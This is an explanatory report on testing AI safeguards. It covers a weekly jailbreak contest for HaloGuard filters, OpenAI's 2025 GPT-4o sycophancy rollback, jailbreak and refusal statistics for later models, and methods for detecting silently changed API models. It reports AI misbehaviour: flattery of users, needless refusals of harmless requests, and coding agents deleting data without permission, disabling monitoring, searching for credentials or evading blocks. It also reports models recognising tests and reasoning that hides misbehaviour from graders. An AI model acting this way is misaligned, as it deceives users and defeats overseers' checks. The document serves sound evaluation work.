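Deployers can also measure test coverage, most simply as the share of policy items with enough test prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a classifier that screens requests, uses a written policy with 2,940 subcategories to track coverage in the classifier's training data. A more detailed list exposes more gaps, but a suite that covers every item can still miss whatever the policy's writers didn't think of.

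A measure based on real use avoids some of this problem. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing from types that never appeared to types that appeared too rarely to support a reliable judgement. It was developed for sensor systems, but a chatbot's owner could adapt it. If 8% of the pharmacy's messages concerned subjects with fewer than five test prompts, its blind spot at that threshold would be 8%. Because the measure weights each subject by how often customers raise it, a rare subject that attackers favour would count for little.

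A search for new attacks needs other metrics. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many of six threat categories the search triggers, how many distinct confirmed weaknesses it finds per unit of time, and how much they differ from known attacks. A falling discovery rate may mean that few weaknesses remain, or that the search is no longer producing new kinds of attack.

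### HaloGuard's weekly contest

Astroware AI makes continued search for failures part of its product. Its HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026, screens requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a companion that screens answers while a model writes them. Anyone can download both.

The company tests the two filters in a weekly contest. For four days, outside contestants attack an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) protected by both filters. The company then spends three days sorting the successful attacks and retraining the filters for the next round.

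Several language models grade attempts to obtain forbidden content as a full success, a partial success or a refusal. Other attempts aim to extract secrets, such as passwords, that the organisers planted in the agent's system. Software checks these for an exact match, so a contestant can't win with a convincing fake. The organisers remove near-duplicates, ban attacks on the graders and pay more for better and more novel attacks. Contestants have to write in English, although they may encode the text, so the contest provides little evidence about other languages.

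Every successful attack has passed both filters, and the company assigns it to the one that should have stopped it:

| What happened | Filter that learns from it |
|---|---|
| The request was harmful under the policy, and the input filter let it through | Input filter |
| The request was acceptable, but the answer became harmful | Output filter |
| The request was harmful in a way the input filter could not have recognised, and the answer became harmful | Output filter |

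In the pharmacy, an open request for a poisonous dose would go to the input filter. A question about a syrup's ingredients that led the chatbot to give a wrong dose without being asked for one would go to the output filter. The rule sends each correction to the filter that had the information to catch the failure, and avoids training the input filter to block innocent questions. But deciding what a filter "could not have recognised" takes judgement. As described, the rule also corrects only the input filter after an openly harmful request, even though the output filter missed the answer.

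When an attack goes to the output filter, a person marks where the answer became harmful and adds a safe answer to the same request. The filter learns from the pair what makes the answer harmful, so it doesn't learn to block the whole subject.

### What the output filter learned

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had mostly learned to judge the request rather than the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs, each made up of a safe and a harmful answer to the same request. It classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. In its training data, 98% of harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so it could do well without using the rest of the answer. A deployer that paired it with an input filter would have had two filters that both relied largely on the request.

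The team wrote 106,043 corrective answers, trained a copy of the filter on them and averaged the copy with the original. The table gives the results on 12,347 answers from six public benchmarks. F1 combines the filter's precision and recall in one score.

| Measure | First version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Harmful answers missed | 30.2% | 19.5% |

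The released version still missed about 30% of harmful answers on WildGuardTest, a benchmark that includes adversarial requests, slightly more than the first version's 28.7%. F1 on this benchmark nevertheless rose from 58.9 to 71.9 because the filter wrongly flagged far fewer safe answers. Many of the safe answers in these benchmarks deal with risky subjects, so the filter would probably flag less than 14.3% of ordinary traffic.

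The improvement may be smaller on new material, because the team based its corrective data partly on the filter's errors on the same six benchmarks. The team removed copies and near-copies of the test items, but the new examples still targeted kinds of mistake that those benchmarks had revealed. *AgentGuard*, by contrast, kept 100 tasks out of its rule-writing.

These results do not show how well the contest works. In July, *HaloGuard 1.0* called for running the contest long enough to publish a "hardening curve", a record of how resistance changes from one version to the next. The report on HaloGuard 2.0 does not include this curve, the number of attacks or the number that succeeded. Even a falling success rate would be hard to interpret, since contestants may lose interest or the best ones may leave. A fairer test would run each week's new attacks on both the old and the retrained filter,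 with some attacks held back from training.

Good–Turing estimation would not help much here either. The contest rewards novelty and removes near-duplicates, so most successes will look like new types whatever the filter's true weaknesses are.

### Patching attacks or blocking a subject

In HaloGuard's contest, the company patches attacks after people find them. Anthropic's first biology rule for Fable 5 blocked nearly the whole subject, including many harmless requests as a safety margin. Patching can block far fewer harmless requests, but an attack that succeeds on the first day of HaloGuard's cycle keeps working until the company deploys the retrained filter about a week later. That delay may be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

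Patching also leaves failures of types the tests missed. With 4 of 60 failures in types seen only once, perfect patches for every known type would still leave about 7% of failures, if future requests resembled past ones. A subject-wide block that missed 5% of harmful requests would leave a similar share. But when attackers adapt, they can get around patches by switching to an unseen type, and their success rate may soon recover. A subject-wide block forces them to disguise the subject itself, which is often harder and can make the answers less useful.

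Patches can have side effects that are not obvious at first. Anthropic's fix for the technique that Amazon reported also blocked routine coding more often. To reduce false alarms, HaloGuard's developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. False alarms halved, but the filter began to treat whole subjects as safe, so recall fell by 17 percentage points. To correct this, the developers added a harmful counterpart to each safe example.

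A developer could start with a broad block where one failure might be catastrophic, then narrow it as evidence builds up, and rely on patches where a mistake is easy to fix. HaloGuard's contest would supply only part of the evidence needed to narrow a block, because it pays for successful attacks but not for finding harmless requests that the filters wrongly stop.

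## OpenAI: checking model updates, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

A test suite can miss even a very common failure if nobody has written a test for it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem. The update had gone through the normal release checks, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why they did not stop it.

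### What the release checks found

OpenAI builds an update from many small changes to the model's training, which it tests separately and then together. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

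The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
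| Small trial with users | Ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the hands-on testing did not identify it, partly because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have found that it lacked a test for it by following Google's advice to base tests on each point of the policy.

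OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a few experts' unease. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poor evidence against the experts' concern because it measured the same kind of approval that the new training score rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would do well in it.

### Why a regression test could not have caught it

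A regression test grades the new model's answers by a stored rule, so it can reveal only changes that the rule measures. Suppose one stored prompt comes from a man who plans to leave his job tomorrow and put his savings into an untried business. The old model asks how he will pay his rent, and the new one congratulates him on his courage. If the grader checks only for illegal or hateful content, both answers pass and the score stays the same.

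Testers can catch excessive agreement only after someone decides that it counts as a failure. They then need prompts that are likely to make a model agree, and a grading rule that separates kindness from flattery. With these, they can use a regression test to check every later version for the same fault. Good–Turing estimates of unseen failure types also depend on the grader, so they would not have filled this gap in testing.

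Testing each change separately can also miss the changes' combined effect. In an invented example, the old model gives over-agreeable answers to 4% of prompts, and each of three changes multiplies that rate by 1.5. In a test of 200 prompts, the old model would give about 8 such answers and a model with one change about 12, a difference that chance could easily explain. A model with all three changes would give about 27. A sycophancy test would therefore probably have missed the problem in the separate changes but found it in the finished model.

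The expert testers could notice a fault that nobody had defined, because they judged the model by their own sense of a good answer. Such impressions are hard to turn into a pass mark, and a tester may dislike a harmless change of style. But testers can collect examples of what bothers them, and the organisation can build a test from those examples before it decides on the release.

### The rollback and the promised changes

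OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It would also treat problems with hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some new models to volunteers first in an "alpha" phase, and improve its stored tests and user trials.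 OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

### Hard cases from real use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Recent models did so well on OpenAI's older safety tests that the tests no longer showed much progress, so the company now also tests models on difficult conversations from real use, chosen because existing models had not answered them well. Failure rates on these tests are therefore much higher than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI runs the tests without ChatGPT's filters to check that the model itself behaves acceptably.

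In some of the conversations about self-harm or violence, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognise it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also runs these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. AILuminate can't test either ability because each of its prompts gets a single answer.

### Paired scores for unsafe answers and needless refusals

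OpenAI measures how often a model answers harmful requests unsafely and how often it refuses harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved on both measures. It did so on the general tests, but the biology results in the system card show a trade-off. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates.

| Biology test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
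|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to severe requests | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Needless refusals of harmless requests | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had sharply cut needless refusals but gave slightly more unsafe answers. Astra nearly eliminated unsafe answers to the severe requests but doubled the needless refusals. Suppose one biology request in 1,000 were severe and the rest harmless. Over 100,000 requests, Astra would give five or six fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuse about 1,100 more harmless requests. That is about 200 extra refusals for each unsafe answer avoided, which may be worthwhile if the answer could help someone make a weapon. The true figures would differ because the test prompts are not a random sample of real requests.

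SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, found the same pattern when it tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The second score matters for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family. Luna refused 87.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks in one test, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. OpenAI had already accepted more inconvenience for cybersecurity users with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. To reduce that inconvenience, OpenAI let users choose to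 retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

### Comparing scores across versions

OpenAI tests the old and new models on the same version of each test, and warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards. Even a slight update to a test can change a model's score. One test blocks a risky command and records whether the model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the original Astra card, but in 7.3% after OpenAI slightly updated the test later in September. A reader comparing the two scores might have mistaken the difference for behavioural drift, a change in how a system answers the same inputs. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores that month because it had set up the tests wrongly.

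The largest differences between the two models are on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

| Subject of the jailbreak | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These figures exaggerate the improvement, because attack programs had designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, as OpenAI points out. If two equally vulnerable models each failed on 10% of all attacks, independently of each other, a suite made up only of attacks that beat the first model would score it at zero and the second at about 90%. Half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. This helps to show that Astra had learned more than the attacks it trained on, but it does not remove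 the bias against the older models.

A comparison is fairer if the attacker can adapt to each model. OpenAI did this with attack programs that converse with the model and change their approach based on its replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding, because a model that resists 98% of independent attempts would pass a 50-attempt test only about 36% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

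OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, much as Williams and colleagues replayed ordinary conversations. It counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra did worse in at least one category, receiving more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. The grader also relied on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less revealing in Astra, so some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that the grader missed.

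A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. In a test of 400 prompts, a fall in the share of safe answers from 97% to 95.5% could easily be due to chance, so the developer might reasonably ignore it. Four such falls would bring the share down to 91%, a clear decline from the original 97%. The developer can guard against this by also testing an older version or by setting a fixed minimum score for every release.

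### Repeating old jailbreaks and looking for new ones

As a regression test before releasing Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks that had worked on earlier systems and found no material loss of resistance. Cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer produced a working exploit on its benchmark, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. However, red teamers searching for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

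One part of the automated searching used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs. The attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the rules for its safeguards, which outsiders can't see. Four private firms also tested the safeguards and were told which layer had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

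SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an outside test caught a drop in refusals in the next major version before its release. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the new model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests more often under similar conditions. SecureBio received early access on 26 October and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra was released publicly on 17 November.

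SecureBio already had a test for this behaviour and results from earlier models, which OpenAI had lacked for sycophancy in 2025. It also tested the layers separately. With its full safeguards on, the product refused every request throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault. Anyone who then got past the outer filters would have met little resistance from the model. The repaired model's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the same test that exposed the fault.

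The tests also change between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a test called Blocker Deception, which was not in Astra's card in September. OpenAI has to run a new test on older models before it can tell whether anything has become worse.

### Limits that depend on who asks

Astra can answer the same request differently depending on the user's account. OpenAI trained the model to apply more than one set of limits and can switch some users to a stricter set.

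| User | How the limits differ |
|---|---|
| Account flagged as high risk | Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally allow. A stricter boundary for dual-use biology is also available |
| Verified security professional | Astra helps with more authorised defensive work |
| User known or predicted to be under 18 | Tighter limits apply to subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders, dangerous activities and emotional reliance |

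OpenAI tested whether Astra would write code showing that a software flaw can be exploited. Defenders use such code to decide which flaws to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the ordinary limits and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. Under Daybreak Blue, it still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, so verification does not remove the limits altogether.

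OpenAI automatically flags accounts when their activity passes certain thresholds, and people review some cases. Repeated attempts to combine software flaws into a larger attack can count against a user even if each request seems acceptable alone. OpenAI calls this enforcement a coarse tool and acknowledges that it may catch legitimate defenders, who can apply for verified access. It reports a safety score of 0.977 out of 1 for the stricter biology boundary, but not how often that boundary causes needless refusals. That rate would be useful because a wrongly flagged researcher is likely to meet many more refusals than an ordinary user.

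Under the limits for teenagers, Astra should also not take part in romantic role play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need help, it should encourage them to contact a parent, teacher or other trusted person. OpenAI first published tests for users under 18 with its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

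OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for teenagers already switched on, so the scores don't account for mistakes about a user's age. If 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers, then ten teenagers would get the adult limits and 45 adults would get the teenage ones. A third of the people under the stricter limits would be adults. An organisation that sets different limits for different users therefore has to test how well it sorts them, as well as how the model treats each group.

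### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning more often showed awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and cautions that good behaviour in a test may not reflect how a model behaves elsewhere. Passing a test may therefore be a weaker reason to relax a filter than it appears. Developers can make tests more like real use and check a sample of real answers after release. Filters outside the model also give some protection if it behaves worse in use than it did in tests.

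### The 2025 promises in the 2026 documents

OpenAI has changed how it communicates about small updates. It released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 without announcing it in advance, but its *Deployment safety* page now lists separate documents for minor releases as well as major ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update on 7 October, 15 days after the company introduced those models, and OpenAI published another addendum for Luna on 29 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Both the 7 October document and the Terra addendum have sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and users under 18.

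The stored tests have also become broader. OpenAI's release checks did not cover emotional reliance in April 2025, but its published evaluations now do. Simulated users hold long conversations with the model, and a grader checks every reply instead of only the last one. Astra broke OpenAI's policies less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in these conversations. User feedback had helped to train the sycophantic model through the thumbs-up score, and OpenAI now also uses feedback to test new models. It takes conversations that users flagged for factual errors and checks whether a new model makes the same mistakes.

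There is less evidence that a fault in behaviour can now stop a release. OpenAI says Astra had to pass tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, including tests of whether it respected restrictions. OpenAI also publishes results for hallucination and deception, but the Astra card does not give a score on either that would have blocked the public launch. It also does not show how much testers' general impressions counted.

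Hands-on testing did change one product. In September OpenAI launched "dots", agents based on Astra that work continuously on a user's behalf. Testers posed as colleagues and online services to try to get private information. After they found weaknesses, OpenAI tightened the rules on when a dot must ask its user for permission, then repeated some of the tests. However, these testers were looking for a known kind of attack, which is different from noticing that a model feels slightly off.

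The Astra card doesn't mention an alpha phase with volunteers. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that it planned to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first, but the purpose was to limit access to dangerous capabilities.

The card also has no section on sycophancy, the one behaviour that OpenAI specifically said it was adding a test for in 2025. The company may run such a test without publishing the results. Its tests of emotional reliance cover some of the same behaviour, but a model could pass them and still tell a user that he is right to quit his job for an untested business plan.

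## Detecting a changed model behind an approved service

OpenAI could test GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor because it knew a new model was coming, but a customer may not know when a model changes. Most organisations use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a supplier's servers and receive text back. An organisation that approved a model in spring has to check for itself whether it is still using the same system in autumn. China's standard requires reassessment after important updates, but a company can only do this if it notices the change.

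### What can change

At least five things can change without any action by the customer.

| What changes | How it can happen | Does naming an exact version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier points a general name at a newer model | Yes, until that version retires |
| Numerical precision | A host stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save money | Not necessarily |
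| System prompt | The supplier edits its own standing instructions | No |
| Filters | The supplier retrains a classifier or moves a threshold | No |
| Servers and routing | A fault sends requests to badly configured machines | No |

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from 2025. Altered system prompts caused three incidents with Grok on X, and infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Changes to filters can also alter a service's behaviour. When Anthropic narrowed its biology block in August 2026, Fable 5 began to answer many more questions under the same name.

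### Version pinning and retirement dates

Version pinning means requesting an exact version of a model, often identified by a date, instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) shows why this matters. The study tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with another group's from August. Harmful behaviours had outnumbered good ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. Results for the older ChatGPT-4o were about the same in both months, so a difference in testing method is unlikely to explain the change. Kaplan points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that OpenAI could redirect the name the testers used to updated versions.

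Pinning a model version works only while the supplier keeps that version running. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61 days in autumn 2026. The fictional safety assessment in Ofcom's discussion paper takes 143 person-days, so three people would need more than 61 days to finish it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can also retire a model sooner for safety or legal reasons.

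GOV.UK Chat's official record lists a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic withdrew from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, a month after the chatbot's official launch. Some cloud companies that offer Claude set their own withdrawal dates, so the Government Digital Service may have been able to use that version for longer.

Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, which is disruptive but hard to miss. Databricks, a data company that hosts other firms' models, redirects requests for some retired models to a replacement, usually the next minor version, so the customer's service keeps running on a model the customer may never have tested.

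### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence of how much an update can change a model's behaviour. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same prompts, including 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers labelled every response to these questions by hand, then repeated the questions with a well-known jailbreak.

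| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much safer on this test. GPT-3.5 answered six more of the plain questions, a difference small enough to be chance.

Most of the public argument was about mathematics. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime, and its score fell sharply between March and June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical essay, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It reported a further test on 500 non-primes, which showed that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The essay argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence that it had lost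 ability. Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The two results probably differ because the essay's test left out numbers with small factors, such as even numbers, which are easy to recognise as non-prime.

The coding results support the essay's distinction. GPT-4's answers ran without editing 52% of the time before the change but only 10% afterwards, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June version's programs worked, up from 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but any product that ran its answers unedited would have broken. An organisation that approves a model for a particular use depends on its behaviour, so a change in that behaviour can invalidate the approval even if the model has lost no ability.

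### Comparing two sets of answers

A deployer can look for change without deciding in advance which behaviour matters. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several answers to each prompt from a reference model and from the API. The reference can be a copy the tester runs if the model's weights are downloadable, or a set of answers saved from the API at approval if the model is closed.

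The test scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then compares the two sets:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity were 0.30 within each set and 0.28 between them, the distance would be 0.04. To see whether chance could produce that figure, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

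The test's power is the chance that it detects a real change. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of change, so the test would miss a typical change nearly a quarter of the time. Power was much lower when the only change was from full to 16-bit precision. An organisation that ran the test daily at the 5% significance level would also get about 18 false alarms a year from an unchanged model.

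In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four versions of Meta's Llama from one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints matched neither the full-precision nor the 16-bit version of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the team did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

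A harmless change of style could cause a failed test, so a failure does not show that the service has become less safe. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns that a pass covers only the samples tested.

### Cheaper alarms

Running such tests every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and a shift in the average probabilities reveals changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

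The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. No provider confirmed a change, though Nebius AI said that it made changes regularly. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. This is reassuring about its pinned versions, but it doesn't rule out about one change per endpoint every 2.3 years. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned the probabilities needed for this monitoring.

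A 2026 method detects a changed model using only its text output. It looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the response, so that the model alternates between them even at its least random setting. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one word then appears every time. If five such prompts each split evenly and the tester tries each one three times, an unchanged model would repeat a single word on a given prompt 25% of the time, but on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

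Daily checks on 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes in 23 days. Together AI's public change log explained one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. This method would probably be less sensitive on Anthropic's recent models, where customers can no longer adjust randomness.

A supplier might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks each answer against a copy of the advertised model and counts those the model would have been very unlikely to write. It first allows for differences in settings between honest suppliers. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, it detected the substitution of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing detected none in the same setting. But API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights to be downloadable, and in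 ordinary use it never detected one of the substitutes, a close relative of the advertised model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest supplier could recognise unusual test queries and send those to the genuine model. Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to single out. However, harmless prompts can miss changes to a filter that blocks only dangerous requests, since the answer to a trivial prompt such as "x" may stay the same. A deployer therefore needs some prompts close to the edge of its policy, both harmful and harmless. Inexpensive checks can run between full tests and alert staff when to bring one forward.

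### Whether newer versions are safer

The evidence that newer models are safer is mixed, which makes it a weak reason to skip retesting. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models, most clearly within a family. But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently improve resistance to attacks, and *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports uneven progress across four generations of Google's Gemma model.

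*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that at least four of five grading models judged successful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts that adapt to the replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
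| Both | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. Franco had to use a newer attacking model against it, which may account for some of the increase. The service also replied to more of the adaptive attacks on Fable 5.1 (76%) than on Fable 5 (56%), which explains part of the difference in results on these attacks. Among attempts that drew a reply, the success rates were closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%. Opus 4.8 failed more often on technical requests, such as exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, so a deployer's risk could rise or fall depending on its product.

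A model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan studied only two small models that he had deliberately altered, but an organisation that shortens a model's reasoning to save money should test it at that setting.

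### Equal totals, different failures

Even a full retest can mislead if the organisation compares only the total number of failures. Suppose the old and new versions of a model are tested on the same 1,000 prompts and each fails 20. The violation rate is 2% both times, even if the new version fails on different prompts. A paired comparison, which matches the two results for each prompt, would show that change.

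| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 965 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 5 |

Only five failures are common to both versions, so the update appears to have fixed 15 and introduced 15 others. If the old failures were rude remarks and the new ones are wrong doses for children, the product is much more dangerous even though its score is the same. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls an answer that goes from right to wrong a "negative flip", and finds no signal that reliably predicts these flips across tasks. The organisation therefore has to rerun the prompts.

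Many of a model's answers can change even when its overall accuracy barely does. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

Pairing also makes it easier to detect a change in the total. McNemar's test, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses to compare results on the same coding problems, ignores prompts with the same result both times. If the model has not changed, the other prompts should be as likely to get worse as to get better. Suppose the new version fails 32 of 1,000 prompts, up from 20, and 18 failures are common to both. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. But 14 prompts got worse and only two got better, and chance would produce a split at least that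 uneven only about 0.4% of the time.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same effect in a real experiment. A model gave in to two kinds of pushback at overall rates that differed by less than one percentage point. But among the questions on which only one kind worked, one worked more than three times as often as the other.

If 15 test results change from pass to fail and 15 change from fail to pass, McNemar's test finds no overall change. It only checks whether the total number of passes has changed, so someone still has to read the 15 new failures.

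### Separating change from chance

Some or all of those 15 may be due to random sampling. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 prompts each have a 25% chance of failing and the rest never fail. Each run would produce 20 failures on average, and two runs would have an average of five in common (80 × 0.25 × 0.25). An unchanged model could therefore produce the table above.

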